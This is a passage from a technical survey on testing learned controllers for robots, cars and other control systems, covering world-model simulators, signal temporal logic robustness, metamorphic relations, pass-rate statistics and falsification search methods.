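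Published driving results show the same weakness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven driving systems' distance from a human's recorded path with their scores in closed-loop simulation. UniAD stayed closest to the human's path, at 0.73 metres, but had the second-worst closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always goes with a better score. Recalculating it from the seven published results gives about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

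Better scoring brings open-loop results closer to closed-loop ones. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight systems. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, still fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in the closed-loop test, because that test penalises driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations building up over a route explain part of the remaining gap, but they didn't test this.

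Replaying recorded traffic also introduces error, because the recorded cars don't brake for the car under test. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving system and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed loop. The paper suggests unreactive traffic as a possible reason.

Replay is useful for diagnosing the simulator, and Zhou and colleagues used it to trace the cause of the flying cans. Their tool repeats the recorded motor commands exactly, with one physics setting changed, so any difference in the result comes from that setting. Replay is less reliable for correcting a score. Replaying LingBot-VA's failures and successes with slower ejections raised its success rate from 83.1 to only 87.3 percent, compared with 98 percent in new closed-loop runs. The two figures involve different repairs, which may explain some of the gap, but a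 robot following recorded commands also can't respond to a can that now stays where the robot put it.

### Learned world models

Writing equations for a magnet is easy. For a robot that folds laundry in a cluttered kitchen, a tester would have to model every object, and also produce realistic camera images, since images are what the controller receives. A world model avoids this by learning to predict. It takes the observations so far and an action, and generates the next observation:

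$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M(o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Most recent world models are video generators that developers have trained further on recordings of robots. To run a test, the tester gives the controller one real image of the starting scene. The controller chooses an action, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the controller uses those images to choose its next action. This repeats until the test ends. A person or another AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

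Simulating the plant is attractive because testing on real hardware takes a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs on real robots.

Several studies have compared the predictions with results from real robots. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model ranked controllers correctly but struggled to imitate how objects behave when the robot handles them. *WorldEval* (2025) reports that predictions from a model trained on 1,400 recorded robot runs correlated strongly with the results of more than 1,000 real trials. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested versions of a two-armed robot's controller, first in familiar scenes and then with new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects. *Persistent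 Robot World Models* (2026) compared three controllers on small tasks such as putting a banana in a box, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six general-purpose controllers.

| Comparison | Controllers | Tasks | Real runs | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo World Simulator, familiar scenes | 8 | 5, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction | over 1,600, including changed scenes | Accurate ranking, strong linear correlation; predicted rates too low |
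| Veo World Simulator, changed scenes | 1 | 5 | included above | Correlation 0.86 across types of change; predicted rates too low |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 | 3 | 5 per task and controller | Higher correlation than an earlier model; predicted performance too high |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 matched sessions | 540 | Correlation 0.983 |

The correlation here is Pearson's, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, so it can be 1 even when every prediction is wrong. For example, if three controllers succeed in 20, 50 and 80 percent of real runs and the model predicts 10, 25 and 40 percent, the correlation is 1. A tester could use this model to pick the best controller, but not to check whether that controller meets a required success rate of 70 percent. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes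 that predicted rates are useful for ranking but don't always match real ones. The correlations are also calculated from few points, since each controller or type of change contributes only one.

The highest figure in the table comes from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model generated each session's video from its first image and recorded actions. The controller never responded to a generated image, so errors couldn't build up through the control loop. The Veo comparison did close the loop, but for only eight seconds per episode.

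Longer runs are harder to simulate. Ma and colleagues ran six video models for 40 seconds, feeding each model's output back in as its next input. Many started plausibly but then failed to keep the camera position or the identities of objects consistent. For the worst model, a standard measure of similarity to the real video fell from 14.1 decibels in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight.

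### Should a world model have to qualify first?

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) argues that results from a world model shouldn't count as safety evidence until the model itself has passed a check. Engineers can check the parts of a conventional simulator against physics or measurements. A generative model has no such parts, and no recordings exist of the futures it generates.

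Oefinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with which actions appear in the model's training data. A driving model learns from recordings of people, who rarely turn the wheel hard at motorway speed. It can predict the effects of ordinary steering well and still have no basis for predicting the effects of a hard turn at that speed. They call this the action-coverage gap. It matters a great deal for testing because a faulty controller is the most likely to do something that no human driver did.

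They propose five levels, each of which requires the ones below it:

- L0: the generated video looks realistic.
- L1: different actions lead to correspondingly different videos.
- L2: the developer declares the conditions and length of run for which the predictions hold, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them.
- L3: when a run fails, testers can tell whether the controller or the simulator was at fault.
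- L4: within the declared conditions, results in the model correlate with real results.

Only at L4 does a verdict count as evidence about the real system.

A test of the lower levels gave two driving models, Vista and Epona, 400 clips with commanded manoeuvres. Vista's video was more realistic by two standard measures, but Vista was the worse simulator. It carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33 percent of clips, compared with 54 percent for Epona and 12.5 percent expected by chance. Vista's path was off by more than half a lane width on average in runs longer than 1.6 seconds, and Epona's was off by that much in runs longer than 3.2 seconds. The test compared only two models, whose videos came from different pipelines, and it measured whether they carried out commands without checking the results against real physics. Nobody has yet taken a model through all five levels.

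The robot studies have measured the gap between generative models and reality in hundreds of paired runs, at least for success rates, which partly contradicts Oefinger and colleagues' claim that this gap is immeasurable. The studies provide the kind of evidence described in L4, but mostly without the declared limits of L2. That evidence seems good enough for ranking similar controllers on ordinary tasks.

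A high correlation isn't enough to make a world model suitable for a search for failures. The controllers and world models in these studies had mostly learned from similar recordings of people operating robots, so the controllers' actions were probably familiar to the models. Even the Veo study's harder tests changed the scene but not the range of actions. A high correlation under those conditions is little evidence of how accurate a model would be for a controller that swings its arm in a way no operator would. One remedy is to train the world models on bad actions too. About half of the paired recordings in Ma and colleagues' benchmark come from learned controllers, and these include failures.

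Results from Ma and colleagues' benchmark also bear on Oefinger and colleagues' claim about realistic video. Across the submitted models, visual fidelity correlated with human scores for how well a generated run matched the real one (0.78), more strongly than any other group of measures. Some of that correlation is built in, because the human score gives two points for predicting the right outcome and one for visual quality. This makes it weaker evidence against the claim. Other measures of appearance were misleading. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to get worse human scores, and a picture that stays frozen whatever the action has a perfectly steady background.

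Short-term prediction accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether a learned simulator will produce working controllers. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained walking controllers inside several learned simulators and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics model. Ranking the simulators by their prediction errors one and eight steps ahead put them partly in reverse order of how well their controllers performed. Every simulator trained from scratch produced controllers that fell over or stood still. The test was also a simulation, so it doesn't show which controllers would walk on the real robot.

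Conventional simulators need checking too, as the flying cans show. Zhou and colleagues traced that fault to one threshold and stopped the ejections by changing it, but a video model has no equivalent line of code to correct.

Until someone can do the same for world models, the failures they predict are more useful than the passes. In the Veo study, the researchers edited hazards into scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos, and reproduced examples of it on the real robot. A tester can check a predicted failure with a few real runs if the scene is safe to set up, but checking a predicted pass would take as many real runs as the world model was meant to replace.

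## Judging outputs by ranges

At the end of a run, the tester has to decide whether the trace is acceptable. Control engineers had standard measures of how well a plant follows its reference long before learned controllers existed. Most output ranges set numerical limits on these measures.

### From control requirements to ranges

*Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2023) gives the example of a motor that has to turn its shaft from 50 to 70 degrees. The shaft should come to rest (stability), within 2 degrees of the target (tracking), no later than 10 seconds after the command (settling time). A tester can check nearly all of this with one range, by requiring the angle to stay between 68 and 72 degrees from second 10 on. The shaft could still tremble inside that range, so the tester needs another rule if trembling matters.

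The researchers also simulated a motor with two faults. In one run the control software contained a calculation error, and in another it ran every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05. Both times the shaft oscillated strongly after each change of target but eventually reached the right angle, so both faults would have passed a check of the final angle alone.

Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026), in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, define the usual measures for an aircraft, for example when the pilot orders a climb from 8,000 to 10,000 metres.

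| Requirement | What it limits | Range for the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state error | The gap between desired and actual value once both have stopped changing | Within 10 m of the desired altitude |
| Rise time | The time taken to get from 10 to 90 percent of the step | From 8,200 to 9,800 m within 180 s |
| Overshoot | How far the value goes past the target | Never above 10,020 m |
| Settling time | The time until the value enters a band around the target and stays there | Between 9,990 and 10,010 m from a set time onward |

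A tester usually needs several of these limits. The rise time starts when the plane reaches 8,200 metres, so a plane that waits a minute before climbing can still meet that limit, but it may miss the settling time. A plane that climbs to 10,300 metres and comes back down can settle in time but still break the overshoot limit. Satellite engineers write requirements the same way. In an example from *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (2022), a sun sensor's signal may overshoot 3,650 microamperes by at most 50.

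### Commands or plant behaviour

A range can apply to the controller's commands or to the plant's behaviour. In the motor, the voltage is the command and the angle is the behaviour. A tester needs a range on the plant's behaviour to find out whether the controller does its job, because many commands can give the same good result.

A range on the commands is appropriate when a command can do harm by itself, whatever the plant does next. Mandrioli and colleagues give the example of a rule against sending voltage spikes above 100 volts to an aircraft's actuators. Testers still don't have to specify the exact command they expect, since the controller may choose any command below the limit.

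A range on the magnet's height can miss failures that a range on the current would catch, and vice versa. A controller could hold the magnet almost still, with its height in range, but overheat the coil by switching the current between its extremes many times a second. A controller that always sends zero current meets any upper limit on the current but drops the magnet.

To check whether a controller's commands stay within range, the tester also has to record them before the simulator limits them. The simulator in the previous section cuts off any current above 4 amperes, so the current reaching the simulated coil would not show whether the controller had commanded more.

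### Signal temporal logic

Sentences such as "it settles within 10 seconds" leave room for argument about when the clock starts and what happens if the signal leaves the range again. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language that removes this ambiguity. Its smallest formulas are inequalities about the signals at one moment, written $h(x(t)) \ge 0$. "Speed at most 120", for example, becomes $120 - \text{speed}(t) \ge 0$. Larger formulas combine these with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and two operators for time:

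- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments in that window.

"A or B" and "if A, then B" can be written using "not" and "and". The full language also has an "until" operator, which can define "always" and "eventually".

If the climb has to settle within 240 seconds in a 600-second run, the requirement is $\mathbf{G}_{[240,600]}(9990 \le \text{altitude} \le 10010)$. Operators can also be nested, with the inner window measured from each moment in the outer one. In ARCH-COMP's chasing-cars benchmark, one requirement is $\mathbf{G}_{[0,70]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(y_5 - y_4 \ge 15)$, where $y_4$ and $y_5$ are the positions of two of the cars. For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between them has to be at least 15 at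 some point in the following 30 seconds.

A formula is true or false for a given trace. Robustness replaces that verdict with a number, which is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the standard definitions, which for a sampled trace are:

$$\rho(h \ge 0,\; t) = h(x(t))$$
$$\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) = -\rho(\varphi, t)$$
$$\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\; t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big)$$
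$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$
$$\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum robustness because every part or moment must satisfy the requirement. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one is enough. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", and negation reverses the sign, so its robustness is the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$.

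The transmission benchmark's requirement AT1 is $\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120)$. By these rules, its robustness is the smallest value of $120 - \text{speed}$ in the first 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the peak speed in that window. The first of the two throttle inputs described earlier gives a peak of 119.6 and passes with a robustness of about +0.4, while the second gives a peak of 120.2 and fails with about −0.2. The first input also takes the car above 120, but only shortly after the 20-second window ends.

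At a speed of exactly 120, the robustness is zero, which doesn't determine whether the output passes. It passes under the requirement used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, which allows speeds of at most 120, but fails under the one used by Khandait and colleagues, which requires speeds below 120.

Robustness measures the margin in the signal's own units and ignores how early the requirement is met. For example, if a plane must reach 9,800 metres within 180 seconds, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,180]}(\text{altitude} \ge 9800)$, the robustness is its highest altitude in that window minus 9,800. A plane that climbs to 9,810 metres in a minute and levels off scores +10, and so does one that only reaches 9,810 metres in the last second. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* mentions other definitions that measure how long before the deadline the event occurs. *Time Robustness in MTL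 and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) adds operators that average over a time window, so the score reflects both time and distance. It keeps positive and negative robustness as separate numbers because they could cancel out in a single average.

### The magnet requirement in full

The settling requirement for the magnet's neural controller combines all these parts. Let $E$ be the error, $|\text{Pos} - \text{Ref}|$, and let $w$ be the permitted error, which ARCH-COMP sets at $0.005 + 0.03 \times |\text{Ref}|$. The requirement is

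$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\Big(E > w \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,(E < w)\Big)$$

At reference 2, $w$ is 0.005 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.065, so the band runs from 1.935 to 2.065. Whenever the magnet is outside the band, it must begin a stay of at least one second inside it within the next 2 seconds. The check stops at second 37 because the last recovery may take up to 3 seconds and the run ends at second 40. In the free input format, jumps in the reference must be at least 3 seconds apart, which leaves just enough time to recover from each one.

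Suppose the magnet is at rest at 1 when the reference jumps to 2 at second 10. The magnet enters the band at second 11.5, overshoots and leaves it at 12.2, peaks at 2.070 at 12.4, then returns at 12.8 and stays inside. Because the magnet is outside the band at second 10, a full second inside has to begin by second 12. The first stay lasts only 0.7 seconds and the second begins too late, so the trace fails. The best one-second window that begins in time has a maximum error of 0.070, so the robustness is 0.065 − 0.070 = −0.005.

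In this formula, adding a constant to the permitted error adds the same constant to the robustness, so the controller missed a pass by 0.005. With a factor of 0.04 instead of 0.03, the permitted error at reference 2 is 0.085, and the same trace passes with a margin of 0.015.

The requirement also allows a magnet to pass when it is outside the band almost two-thirds of the time. If the magnet repeatedly stays outside for just under 2 seconds and then inside for just over 1 second until the run ends, it always recovers in time. The formula sets no limit on how far outside the band it may go. A tester can exclude this behavior by adding a rule that the magnet, once settled, must stay in the band until the reference next changes.

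### How wide should the range be?

In ARCH-COMP 2026, random testing with free-format inputs found a violation in each of the ten trials at factor 0.03, after an average of 38.6 runs. With the same controller, plant and inputs, it found none at factor 0.04 in ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each. At reference 2, the larger factor widened the band by only 0.02 on each side.

Widening the band made the controller's failures rare enough for random testing to miss, but didn't eliminate them. ForeSee, a search tool in the same competition, still found violations at 0.04 in nine of ten trials, after an average of 326 runs. FReaK, a tool from the previous year's competition, found them in all ten trials with about 31 runs each, according to results listed by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues.

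Khandait and colleagues give no physical reason for either factor, which is fine for a benchmark that compares search tools. A safety test needs a physical reason for the width of its band, because otherwise anyone can turn a failure into a pass by widening it.

The best way to justify an output range is to derive it from the harm it should prevent. Suppose the magnet carries a part through a gap with 0.1 of clearance on each side. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.01 and the simulation by 0.015, the permitted error is 0.1 − 0.01 − 0.015 = 0.075. ARCH-COMP's band at factor 0.03 is narrow enough at reference 2, but at reference 3 it allows 0.095, which is too wide. The harm here doesn't depend on the height, so the band shouldn't widen with the reference.

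The time limit also needs a reason. If a motor can carry twice its rated current for up to 5 seconds without damaging its insulation, a tester should accept excursions to that current of at most 5 seconds, less a margin.

In *Automated Testing of Simulink/Stateflow Models in the Automotive Domain*, Matinnejad (2016) requires that once the error has fallen to a first limit, it must not exceed a second one, because a sharp change near the target could damage physical devices. He also measures overshoot relative to the size of the step, since a small change of reference can cause a relatively large overshoot. An overshoot of 20 metres is 1 percent of a 2,000-metre climb but 20 percent of a 100-metre one. The relative figure is better at exposing a badly tuned controller, but only the absolute overshoot matters if the danger is another aircraft overhead.

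If testers run a learned controller and set the range just outside the errors they observe, the range is good for noticing later changes in the controller, but it can't show that the controller was acceptable to begin with.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of simulated robot runs and expected the two runs in most pairs to follow nearly the same path. They set three limits on the distance between the paths, using percentiles of the distances observed in a preliminary analysis, and then adjusted the limits manually with experts. A separate check on whether the robot completed its task found 4,295 failures, regardless of the distance limit.

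| Distance limit | Approximate percentile | Failures found by either check | Pairs that broke the expected relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 20th | 7,822 | 7,182 (77%) |
| 0.2 m | 50th | 6,286 | 4,510 (48%) |
| 0.3 m | 80th | 5,177 | 2,300 (25%) |

If every pair had to stay below the limit, limits set at these percentiles would fail about 80, 50 and 20 percent of pairs by construction. The actual shares are close to that, so they reflect how the researchers chose the limits more than how safe the robots are. Limits set the same way for a robot with half the deviation would fail about as many pairs. The individual failures are still worth examining, but a meaningful pass rate would need a limit justified independently of the measured deviations, such as the distance from the arm's path to the nearest fragile object.

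The tester should set the width of an output range before running the tests, whatever the reason for choosing it. If the tester publishes the worst robustness with the verdict, readers with a stricter or looser limit can judge the result themselves.

### When a verdict or margin misleads

Calculating robustness may involve comparing numbers with different units. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. At a speed of 60 and an engine speed of 4,450, the margins are 60 and 300, so the robustness is 60. The engine is within 7 percent of its limit, but the robustness reflects only the car's speed. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem.

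The verdict is still correct, because the sign doesn't depend on the units. But the margin is misleading, including as a guide for a search. The simplest fix is to divide each margin by its limit, which gives 0.5 for the speed and 0.06 for the engine. ForeSee avoids comparing margins by calculating a numerical margin for one part of the formula at a time and checking the other parts only as true or false. It learns by trial which part to pursue.

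A trace can also pass an "if" requirement just because the condition is false. ARCH-COMP's requirement AT6a is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the first 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. If the engine reaches 5,000 rpm during those 30 seconds, the condition is false and the trace passes at any car speed. Its robustness is then at least 2,000, which looks like a large margin. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) proposes testing each trace against a second formula, which states that the condition never occurs. A trace that satisfies this formula passed the original requirement trivially.

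Such empty verdicts are common with some ordinary test inputs. The standard STL templates for overshoot, rise time and settling time apply only after a sudden step in the reference, so the verdict on an input without a step doesn't depend on the controller. Mandrioli and colleagues generated 200 inputs of each of several shapes for a drone and for a light aircraft. When straight lines joined the control points, only 1 percent of the drone's inputs and 10 percent of the aircraft's contained such a step. When the inputs mixed slopes and flat stretches, 0 percent of the drone's and 17 percent of the aircraft's did.

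A tester can solve this by using inputs with real steps. Mandrioli and colleagues instead rewrite the requirements in terms of frequencies. They split each signal into slow and fast oscillations and compare the strength of these oscillations in the reference and in the plant's response. Overshoot then appears as an oscillation that is stronger in the response than in the reference. At least 99 percent of their inputs met the conditions of the new requirements. Where both the old and new requirements applied, they captured the intended properties about equally well. However, a limit on an oscillation's strength is harder to justify in terms of harm than a limit in metres.

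Training can also produce a controller that meets a requirement by avoiding the situation it covers. Bacchiani (2026) shows this in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* with an agent that must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent steps on a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both squares and the other avoids "act", so both meet the requirement and earn the same reward.

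Bacchiani's test makes "reset" impossible on paper and checks the trace again. The path that avoids "act" still passes, so the rule about "reset" played no part in its success. The other path now fails. His vacuity score is the share of successful traces in which the rule played no part:

$$V = 1 - P(\text{the rule mattered} \mid \text{the trace met the requirement})$$

The score is 1 for an agent that always avoids "act" and 0 for one that always takes the other path. He also calculates the lowest score that any sufficiently successful agent could reach in the same environment. This helps separate agents that avoid the situation from those that never had the chance to meet it.

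A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a car that keeps well away from pedestrians may be safer than one that brakes for them at the last moment. But passing tests by keeping its distance isn't evidence that the car can brake. A tester who needs that evidence has to place a pedestrian where the car must brake.

Ranges also miss problems in behaviour they don't cover. In the robot tests of Valle and colleagues, the robot must lift an object at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames to pass the check for picking it up. Checks like this often passed runs with unstable grasps, minor collisions or needlessly long paths. Testers can add a range for each problem they know about, such as a limit on contact force, and watch a sample of passing runs to find others.

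A controller's output can also leave the permitted range because the controller did the right thing. For example, a car that crosses a lane marking to avoid a child violates a lane-keeping requirement. If the tester counts this as a failure, developers may remove the behaviour when they tune the controller. It is better to write the exception into the requirement's formula, or to rank the requirements so that avoiding a collision comes before staying in lane.

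### When nobody knows the right range

Testers sometimes know how two traces should relate even when they can't say what a good trace looks like. A rule that describes this relationship is called a metamorphic relation. To check it, the tester runs the system, changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect, runs it again and compares the results.

In the example of the path-following car from the earlier sections, the physics are the same on the left and right, so mirroring the starting position should mirror the path. The previous section's second controller, $u_2 = -0.01 + 0.05\,d + 2\,\theta$, settles 20 centimetres to one side of the path. It settles on the same side when started from the mirrored position, 40 centimetres from where the mirror image of the first run ends. The tester can therefore detect the bias without deciding how far from the path a car may drive.

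Valle and colleagues applied five relations to controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Three of the changes should leave the path nearly the same:

- replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick";
- adding an object 10 centimetres away from the target;
- changing the brightness of the light.

Negating the instruction, as in "don't pick the apple", should change the robot's path by at least a set minimum. Moving the target by a distance $\Delta p$ should change the path by between $\alpha\,\Delta p$ and $\beta\,\Delta p$, so a robot fails if it ignores the move or overreacts to it.

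The study covered five controllers, two simulated robots and four tasks, with 9,320 pairs of runs. At the strictest limit, the relations flagged 3,527 pairs in which the robot still completed its task. The added object caused the most violations in most combinations of controller and task. In a sample of 192 failures that two experts described, the relations exposed more collisions and unstable movements, while the task checks mostly caught unfinished tasks.

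A relation can't detect a controller that is wrong in the same way in both runs. A robot that never moves, for example, has the same path whatever the light. Valle and colleagues started only from runs that had completed the task, which excludes such cases, although the reason they gave was that failed runs could have inflated the number of failures the relations found. Some controllers also act differently when the input is the same, so a tester should run the original input several times and count a difference as a violation only if it is larger than the usual variation.

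Devising good relations takes effort. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes earlier work that automatically varied the geometry and surroundings of simulated drone flights and found collisions and perception failures. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) uses language models to derive relations from written requirements for packaged simulation models with declared inputs and outputs. Because language models' answers vary, it generates the relations first and refines them in a separate step.

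If the learned controller replaces an older one, the tester can use the old one as a reference. The tester runs both in closed loop on the same inputs, and the new one passes if the plant's largest error or settling time, for example, is no worse than under the old one. The comparison needs a tolerance, at least to allow for small numerical differences when the two run on different machines.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the toy plant from the first section, controller A halves the error at each step and controller B removes 60 percent of it. B passes with A as the reference because its error is never larger, but A fails with B as the reference because its error is larger after the first step. Both still meet the original limit of 0.1 after four steps. The comparison can also miss faults in the old controller, since a new controller that crashes in all the same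 cases is no worse. The method works best when the old controller has a long record of safe use and the test inputs resemble those it handled in that time.

### When behaviour is random

Sensor noise, random pushes and randomness in the controller's actions can make the same input pass on one run and fail on the next. A single run is then weak evidence, so the requirement must also set a minimum probability of meeting the range, such as 90 percent.

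Bacchiani can calculate this probability exactly because his test worlds have a limited number of states. For most simulated plants, testers have to estimate it from repeated runs, and the estimate is poor when there are few of them. A controller that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of at least nine successes in ten runs, so it would often pass a 90 percent requirement. With 100 runs, its chance of at least 90 successes falls to 0.6 percent. But a controller that succeeds exactly 90 percent of the time would fail about 42 percent of these 100-run tests, so developers who want to pass reliably need a controller that is clearly better than the requirement.

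The required rate, like the width of a range, should depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Dropping a cup once in a thousand tasks may be tolerable, but crushing a finger that often is not, so each kind of failure needs its own requirement and rate.

Pooling runs from different inputs can also hide which inputs fail. A pass rate of 95 percent over 20 inputs can mean that every input fails occasionally, or that 19 always pass and one always fails. In the humanoid robot test from the first section, the best model's success rate falls from 61 percent to 44 percent without the three tasks it completed every time. Repeating each input several times and reporting its rate separately shows these differences.

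Averaging the robustness across runs instead of counting passes also hides failures. If nine runs have a robustness of +0.03 and the tenth has −0.05, the average is +0.022, which looks like a pass even though the tenth run broke the requirement.

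## Searching for inputs that cause a failure

If only a few permitted inputs break a requirement, a tester can run thousands of tests without meeting one of them. Falsification is a deliberate search for such an input, called a counterexample. Most methods use robustness as a guide. Let $p$ be the list of numbers that defines an input, $B$ the box of permitted lists, and $\rho(p)$ the robustness of the resulting trace. The problem is then

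$$\min_{p \in B} \rho(p)$$

The search can stop at the first $p$ with $\rho(p) < 0$, so it doesn't need to find the minimum of $\rho$. Until then, it relies on the assumption that a passing input with a smaller margin is probably closer to a failure.

Every method repeatedly chooses an input, runs the simulation and calculates the robustness. The methods differ in how they use past results to choose the next input. Researchers usually compare them by the number of simulations they need, because a single run of a detailed model can take hours.

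### Random sampling

If a fraction $q$ of the permitted inputs causes a failure, random sampling needs $1/q$ runs on average to find a failure, and its chance of finding at least one in $n$ runs is $1-(1-q)^n$. Random sampling averaged 38.6 runs for the magnet's basic settling requirement (factor 0.03, free format), so about 2.6 percent of the inputs it drew must cause a failure. If only one input in 10,000 did, 1,500 runs would have a 14 percent chance of finding a failure.

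Random sampling doesn't use robustness, so misleading robustness values don't affect it. Extra input dimensions don't affect it either, unless they make failures rarer. It is therefore the natural baseline for every other method.

Small changes can make random sampling more efficient. One variant sets every control point to its minimum or maximum, which works well when failures need extreme inputs such as full throttle. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) instead spreads the tests out by placing each new one as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next is at 1 and the one after at 0.5. The tester also names the value that should be hardest for the controller, such as a high starting speed for a robot balancing a pole, and the method tries values near it first. This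 method needed less than half as much testing as random sampling.

### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

Simulated annealing makes a small change to the current input and simulates the result. If the robustness falls, the search moves to the new input. If the robustness rises by $\Delta$, the search still accepts the new input with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls over time. For example, the search accepts a rise from 0.03 to 0.05 with a probability of 37 percent at $T = 0.02$ and 2 percent at $T = 0.005$. Accepting rises early in the search helps it escape from a region where the robustness is low but never negative.

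Evolutionary search keeps a group of inputs, combines and alters the best ones, and discards the rest. ForeSee, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, uses a version called CMA-ES, which draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and stretches that distribution towards the best inputs in the batch.

Both methods fail when robustness is flat. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that the gear is a whole number in the transmission benchmark's gearbox requirements, so robustness takes only fixed values such as 0.5. A small change to the throttle usually leaves robustness the same, which gives the search no direction to follow.

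ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing, avoids this by adding a score that engineers write for each requirement. For the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, its developers gave robustness no weight. In the free format, ATheNA broke the first-gear requirement in five of ten trials, while random testing broke it in one. ATheNA never broke the fourth-gear requirement, which random testing broke in three trials. A hand-written score can help a lot, but a wrong guess about what causes the failure can make the search worse than random testing.

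### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, usually a Gaussian process. For a new input $p$, the model predicts the robustness as

$$m(p) = k(p)^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y$$

Here $y$ lists the robustness values of the earlier runs, $k(p)$ measures how similar $p$ is to each earlier input, $K$ measures how similar those inputs are to each other, and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of earlier results. The model gives an uncertainty $s(p)$, which is larger when $p$ is far from every tested input.

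An acquisition function then decides which input to simulate next. A simple one picks the input with the lowest value of $m - 2s$. Suppose input A has a predicted robustness of $m = 0.03$ with an uncertainty of $s = 0.005$, and input B has $m = 0.06$ and $s = 0.05$. Their scores are 0.02 and −0.04, so the search simulates B next. B has the higher predicted robustness, but the prediction is so uncertain that B could well fail.

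Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar inputs have similar robustness. This assumption fails where a tiny change in the input makes the robustness jump, for example when the magnet just misses a deadline. The method also scales poorly to many dimensions, because a few hundred runs leave most of the input box far from any tested input. More runs also slow the calculation, since the time to solve the equation above grows with roughly the cube of their number.

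Part-X, a method in the ARCH-COMP tool Ψ-TaLiRo, reduces the problem of jumps in robustness by dividing the input box into regions and fitting a separate model in each. Robustness then only has to be continuous locally.

### Surrogate models

A Gaussian process learns from one number per run, but a surrogate model can use the whole trace. It is a fast approximation of the plant and controller together, and the search for a failure takes place mostly inside it. In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

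```
given: simulator S, requirement R, permitted inputs B, budget N

data = empty list
u = random input from B
repeat N times:
    trace = S(u)                          # one slow, real simulation
    if robustness(R, trace) < 0:
        return u                          # confirmed counterexample
    add (u, trace) to data
    M = surrogate fitted to data
    u = input in B with the lowest robustness(R, M(u))   # many fast runs
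return "no counterexample found"
```

Each round has to start with a real simulation, because the surrogate may predict a failure that doesn't happen. A false prediction is still useful, since the simulation's trace provides accurate data for the region where the surrogate was wrong.

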